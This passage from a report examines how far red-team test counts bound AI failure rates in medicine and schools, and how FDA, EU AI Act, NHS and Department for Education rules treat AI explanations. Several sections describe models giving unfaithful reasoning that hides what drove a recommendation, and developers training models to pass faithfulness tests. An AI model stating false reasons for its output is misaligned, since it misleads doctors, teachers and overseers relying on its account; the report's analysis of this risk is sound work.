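*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models and credits the statistical result to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). After 520 clean tests, the bound is still 0.57%.

A threshold of no failures in 300 tests is strict. A tutor with a failure rate of 0.5%, which is low enough to meet the claim, would pass only 22% of the time. The chatbots in Liu's study of college courses gave incorrect content in 2.1% of conversations, even after the researchers improved the chatbots' instructions. A tutor that failed that often would have about a 0.2% chance of passing.

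A fairer design uses more tests and allows a few failures. One failure in about 475 tests, or two in about 630, also gives a bound of 1%. The tutor with the 0.5% rate would pass the 630-test design about 39% of the time. The school has to choose the number of tests in advance, because the bound would no longer hold if it kept testing until the results looked good enough.

The formula also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they miss one in five, 300 tests with no observed failures support a bound of 3/(300 × 0.8), or 1.25%, rather than 1%. The formula assumes that the tests are independent, too. Suppose a school writes 30 equations and makes ten versions of each by changing the numbers. If the tutor tends to get all ten versions of an equation right or all ten wrong, the school learns little more than it would from 30 tests, and the bound is closer to 10%.

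### When the bound stops applying

The bound applies only to the version of the model that the school or hospital tested. If the supplier replaces that version, the old results suggest that the new one may also be good, but they don't count as tests of it. Sixty tests of the new version with no failures would lower the bound only to 5%. Even a small update that improves average performance can introduce a new false rule. Where users see a summary of the chain of thought, the supplier could also change the stated reasoning by changing the model that writes the summary.

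Both worked cases therefore assume that the model stays the same, and an update should suspend the claim until someone repeats the tests. The Alan Turing Institute says that how to revise an assurance case when a system changes is an open research question. A practical compromise might be to keep the old version available until the new one passes the tests.

Unrepresentative questions weaken the bound in a different way, because more of them don't help. Suppose a hospital tests the assistant only on typical chest pain, and its failure rate there is 1%. If a fifth of real patients have unusual symptoms, for which the rate is 10%, the overall rate is:

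0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

The hospital could run 3,000 more tests on typical cases without discovering this. Exam questions are especially risky substitutes for real cases. Ren and colleagues found that they often lack essential clinical context. The model may also have seen them in training. Zhou and colleagues estimated that MedGemma-27B had seen 25% of the MedThink-Bench questions. On questions that seemed new to the models, MedGemma's accuracy was notably lower, although its reasoning score hardly changed.

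A hospital can reduce these problems by drawing its test cases at random from recent records, with separate samples for patient groups it is worried about. It also needs fresh cases for each round, because if the supplier fixes the failures found in one set and is retested on the same set, a pass shows mainly that those fixes worked.

### What has been tried in practice

The Alan Turing Institute's method is in use, at least in research projects. Burr's talk abstract, *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of AI*, reports that two publicly funded projects, in healthcare and aviation, were using it. The institute's *Applying argument-based assurance to AI-based digital mental health technologies* describes a template for arguing that a mental health tool is explainable. The institute developed the template with stakeholders after a series of events in 2022. It sets out which claims to make, but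 a developer still has to supply the evidence. The institute's *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare* adds two case studies about fairness and health equity.

The link between these cases and tests of a chain of thought is less developed. On the Alan Turing Institute's *Project Information* page, access to the catalogue of techniques from inside the case-building tool is listed as "Coming Soon". *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes an "assurance card" for AI systems and fills one in for a system that advises whether a patient with kidney disease can take a blood thinner. The numbers on the card are illustrative, and the approach has not yet been tested as a whole.

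The studies of step grading, step rewards, error prediction and withheld answers all used benchmark questions or saved transcripts, so they don't show what happens when doctors or pupils use a tool with these checks. Liu's study of course chatbots is the closest to a trial in real use, but it did not involve an assurance case.

Expert time may be a bigger obstacle than the method. Physicians took about 3,700 minutes to grade a model's reasoning on the 500 MedThink-Bench questions, or roughly seven and a half minutes per question. At that speed, each of the two specialists in the chest pain case would need about 37 hours to check 300 answers. They would probably need longer, since a patient's record is longer than an exam question, and they would have to repeat the check after each update.

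## What do regulators require of explanations in medicine and education?

Testing a model's reasoning takes a lot of expert time, so many suppliers will do it only if a regulator makes them. Regulators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom ask for various kinds of explanation, but their rules contain much less about whether those explanations must be true.

### The American exemption for software that a doctor can check

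In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that helps health professionals make decisions has not counted as a device, so its maker can sell it without FDA review. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria, all of which the software must meet:

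1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from tests and monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations.

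Software that makes such recommendations to patients can't use this exemption, because the third criterion covers only professionals.

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). It issued the current version, with a minor correction, on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, and makers can meet the criteria in other ways.

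For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers disclose what the software is for, what patient information it needs, how they developed and validated it, and what data they relied on. It also recommends that the software display anything unusual about the individual case, such as a missing test result. These recommendations apply even if the software is complex or proprietary.

Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. One of the FDA's examples of a device is software that uses ECG reports and blood tests to identify patients who may be having a heart attack. An assistant that advised emergency doctors on chest pain would therefore almost certainly be a device. The National Law Review points out that the FDA might consider many other healthcare decisions time-critical too.

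The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. Its examples include a tool that names one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. A doctor using such a tool has no list of alternatives to compare, so the stated reasons matter more.

### Could unfaithful reasoning meet the American test?

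That depends on what "the basis" of a recommendation means. Suppose a model recommends one of two arthritis drugs and cites a guideline and the patient's kidney function. Both reasons are true. But what decided the matter for the model was a line in a referral letter stating that this drug would be best, and the model doesn't mention the letter. (Linzmayer and Elhadad found that GPT-5.4 was much more likely to follow an assertion when it came from an authority.)

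The doctor can review the evidence that supports the recommendation by checking the guideline and the kidney results, but has not seen what led the software to make the recommendation. Whether the doctor can review the basis therefore depends on which of these "basis" means.

The FDA's guidance partly supports both readings. It recommends giving doctors the guidelines and studies behind a recommendation, which they can judge for themselves. But it also recommends showing how the software applied its logic to the patient. In one example, software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram fails the fourth criterion, partly because the doctor has no information about the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". An explanation that left out the referral letter would seem to have the same fault.

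For older software, the two readings usually led to the same result. A program that checks a patient's record against a guideline's criteria can print the rule it applied, and that rule both supports the recommendation and produced it. A language model, however, can print the same rule without having used it to produce its recommendation.

Unfaithful reasoning that hides a key influence should probably fail the criterion as the FDA describes it, but it could easily pass in practice because the guidance doesn't call for a perturbation test or any other evidence of faithfulness. The guidance mentions that some developers may need usability testing, but doctors could find an explanation clear and easy to use without knowing that it was unfaithful. The statute also refers to what the software is *intended* to do, so a maker might argue that its software meets the wording even if the model's reasoning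 is sometimes incomplete.

Software that fails the test becomes a device rather than being banned, and the FDA can then review it for safety and effectiveness. An awkward side effect of the exemption is that a convincing explanation can help software avoid a review that might have shown the explanation to be wrong.

The exemption also assumes that doctors will not rely too heavily on a recommendation if they can review its basis. The dermatologists who gave up correct answers when a cited passage seemed to support a wrong one are evidence against this.

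### Which uses are high-risk in the European Union?

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems that it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can fall into that class. The first covers AI that is a product regulated under the laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an independent assessment. The second covers AI with a use listed in Annex III.

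Most diagnostic software counts as high-risk by the first route, through the EU's medical device rules. In RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, the lawyer Nils Lölfing estimates that this route covers devices of roughly Class IIa and above, along with most laboratory tests. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally at least Class IIa. The second route covers a few health uses. These appear in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, which includes systems used to triage emergency patients, decide who is eligible for public healthcare or set the price of health insurance.

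In education, the second route covers admissions, the evaluation of learning, placement at a level of study and the detection of cheating in tests. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page gives examples. A tool that proposes grades for work that counts towards a final mark is high-risk, and so is a learning assistant that reports on pupils' progress, if teachers use the reports to help decide grades. A language app that students choose to use and that doesn't lead to a qualification is not high-risk, and neither is a tool that corrects pronunciation but plays no part in grading.

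This leaves out many of the explanations that pupils learn from. An AI tutor that has no influence on marks or placement probably isn't high-risk, even if it teaches a pupil a false rule about equations that the pupil may use for years. The boundary isn't entirely clear, because Annex III also covers evaluations used to steer a pupil's learning. Yet the Commission's examples of out-of-scope systems include one that creates personalised learning pathways for pupils with dyslexia, autism or ADHD.

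Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, and a general chatbot's supplier may not intend it for marking or diagnosis. But under Article 25, anyone who gives such a system a high-risk purpose can take on the supplier's duties. A school that used a general chatbot to grade exams could therefore take on those duties.

### What the AI Act requires

*Article 13*, as it currently appears on the European Commission's page, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The supplier must provide correct instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, but Article 13 doesn't require the explanations that the system writes to be correct. The instructions need to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a supplier can apparently sell a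 high-risk system that gives no reasons.

However, the reasons a language model gives are part of its output, so a marking tool's comment that "the evidence is thin" is as much an output as the grade. Arguably, the supplier's accuracy figures should therefore cover the comments too. Article 13 does not settle this, and a supplier could report only how often its grades match those of examiners.

The European Commission's *Article 14* page covers human oversight. Suppliers must enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Awareness alone may not help much. In one of Vicente and Matute's experiments, most participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, and many followed it anyway.

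An explanation that leaves out what drove the output makes the output harder to interpret correctly. An assessor could therefore argue that Article 14 requires some degree of faithfulness, but the article doesn't mention faithfulness or describe a way to test it.

Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of most kinds of Annex III system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or rights. The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and of the main elements of the decision.

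A student who failed a course after an AI tool graded the exam could use this right, but a patient whose doctor used diagnostic software generally could not, because such software usually comes under Annex I.

The organisation using the model must give the explanation. If someone complained about the essay that lost marks for its length but got a comment about thin evidence, the school could answer that the tool proposed the mark, the teacher approved it and the main reason was thin evidence. That answer would be clear but false, and the school might not know it was false. A court could well decide that a false explanation isn't meaningful, but Article 86 doesn't require the school to check whether its explanation is true.

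EU data protection law comes closer to requiring faithfulness. In a 2025 ruling about a credit score, the EU's Court of Justice held that people subject to automated decisions can ask for the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Made-up reasons would not meet that requirement. But the right covers significant decisions that a machine effectively makes alone, so it does not normally apply when a doctor or teacher really makes the decision.

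### When the European duties apply

The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new date depends on why a system counts as high-risk.

| Example | Route | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
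| Tool that grades exams | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Tool that places pupils in sets by ability | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| System that triages emergency patients | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Diagnostic software that needs an independent assessment | Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Pronunciation app with no role in grading | Not high-risk | No high-risk duties |

An emergency triage system can also be a medical device. On a plain reading, the earlier date would then apply, because Annex III lists emergency triage.

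Systems already on the market by the relevant date don't have to comply unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing the underlying language model would probably count as a significant change, but a small update might not. A supplier that launched a marking tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design without complying. If the tool is for public authorities, however, it must comply by 2 August 2030 even if its design hasn't changed.

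The right to an explanation in Article 86 formally applies already. The Omnibus did not postpone it, and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general date of application is still 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply yet, and the exception for systems already on the market covers the whole Act apart from its bans. It is therefore doubtful whether anyone can use the right now.

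According to the European Commission, one duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Suppliers must design their systems so that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI. A pupil must be able to tell that a tutor is a machine, but the duty does not cover whether the tutor's explanations are right.

The duties for medical software could still shrink. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws give equivalent protection, and it can limit the AI Act's requirements in those cases, including Articles 13 and 14. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also amend the medical device rules and, as LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) explains, move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to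 products in Section B, so any duty to make a diagnostic system's output interpretable would have to come from the device rules. The Omnibus made this move for machinery but left medical devices in Section A.

### Safety cases in the NHS

England's health service already requires a form of assurance case, which it calls a clinical safety case. The standard DCB0129 covers manufacturers of health IT systems, and DCB0160 covers the organisations that deploy them, such as hospitals. Manufacturers and deployers must each appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a log of hazards, and write a report arguing, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use.

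The versions issued in 2018 predate modern chatbots and set no requirements for a model's stated reasoning. But a safety case can still include that reasoning as a hazard or a safeguard.

Suppose a manufacturer lists the hazard that the assistant's convincing reasons lead a doctor to send home a patient who is having a heart attack. The manufacturer estimates how severe and likely the harm is, then adds a safeguard, such as an instruction to check every reason against the chart. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to verify that its safeguards work, so it would need evidence that doctors catch bad reasons, which is more than the American or European rules clearly require. The hospital would have to consider the same hazard in its own emergency department, where doctors may have less time than the manufacturer assumed.

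This works only if someone thinks of the hazard. A safety officer will readily think of wrong advice that harms a patient, but right advice with a false reason is harder to think of because the harm comes later. A hospital could therefore produce a thorough safety case without ever examining the model's reasoning.

### Standards for AI products in English schools

The Department for Education published its expectations for generative AI products in schools and colleges in January 2025 and revised them as product safety standards in January 2026. The standards cover matters such as harmful content, monitoring, security, privacy and testing. The revision added pupils' cognitive and emotional development and protection from manipulation. The standards are guidance for suppliers and schools and carry no legal penalties of their own.

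The part on cognitive development is the most relevant to reasoning. It aims to stop products from doing pupils' thinking for them, so a tutor should offer hints or steps before a full solution. This affects how much of an explanation pupils see and when, but it doesn't establish whether the explanation is true, and a false hint can mislead a pupil as badly as a false answer.

A tutor can also improve in one of these respects while getting worse in the other. When Liu and colleagues gave course chatbots new instructions, the chatbots made fewer errors but more often gave answers away too early. A school that checked only whether a tutor held back answers would have preferred the original version, which made more errors.

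Under the standards, suppliers should also test new versions before release. This would be a good time for teachers to check a sample of explanations, but the standards focus on safety and set no pass mark for correct teaching.

### Is providing an explanation enough?

None of these rules specifically requires evidence that a model's explanation is sound, consistent with its answer or faithful.

| Rules | What someone must provide | Closest they come to testing an explanation |
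|---|---|---|
| FDA's fourth criterion | The basis for a recommendation, in a form that a professional can review | Usability testing, in some cases |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Output that people can interpret and override | Accuracy figures, if they cover the reasons |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | No test |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | A clinical safety case | Evidence that safeguards work, if explanations are one of them |
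| Department for Education standards | A product that is safe for pupils and doesn't do their thinking for them | Safety tests of new versions |

Regulators have good reasons not to require a particular test of faithfulness yet, since researchers disagree about how to measure faithfulness and developers might train their models to pass the test. Those reasons don't apply to consistency or soundness, which experts can check by reading a sample of explanations. A doctor could hardly "review the basis" for a recommendation if the explanation contradicted it, yet the FDA doesn't ask makers how often this happens.

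The technical standards that suppliers will use to comply with the AI Act could fill part of this gap. For example, they could define a marking tool's accuracy to cover its comments as well as its grades.

### Where professional bodies go further

In June 2025 the American Medical Association adopted a policy that medical AI tools should be explainable, meaning that doctors can interpret their explanations and act on them. It wants an independent body, such as a regulator or medical society, to decide whether a tool is explainable, instead of relying on the developer's claims. This goes further than the FDA's exemption, under which a maker can judge its own software. The policy also states that explanations are no substitute for clinical trials and other evidence of safety. But it doesn't set a test of faithfulness, so the independent body would have to choose one.

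The UK exam boards' joint guidance allows teachers to use AI to help mark coursework that counts towards qualifications, but not as the sole marker. The teacher must review all of the student's work and decide the mark, whatever the AI suggested. A teacher who does this can give the student their own reasons, so it matters less whether the AI's comments were faithful. The rule is hard to enforce because a teacher who has seen the AI's suggested mark may read the work with that mark in mind.
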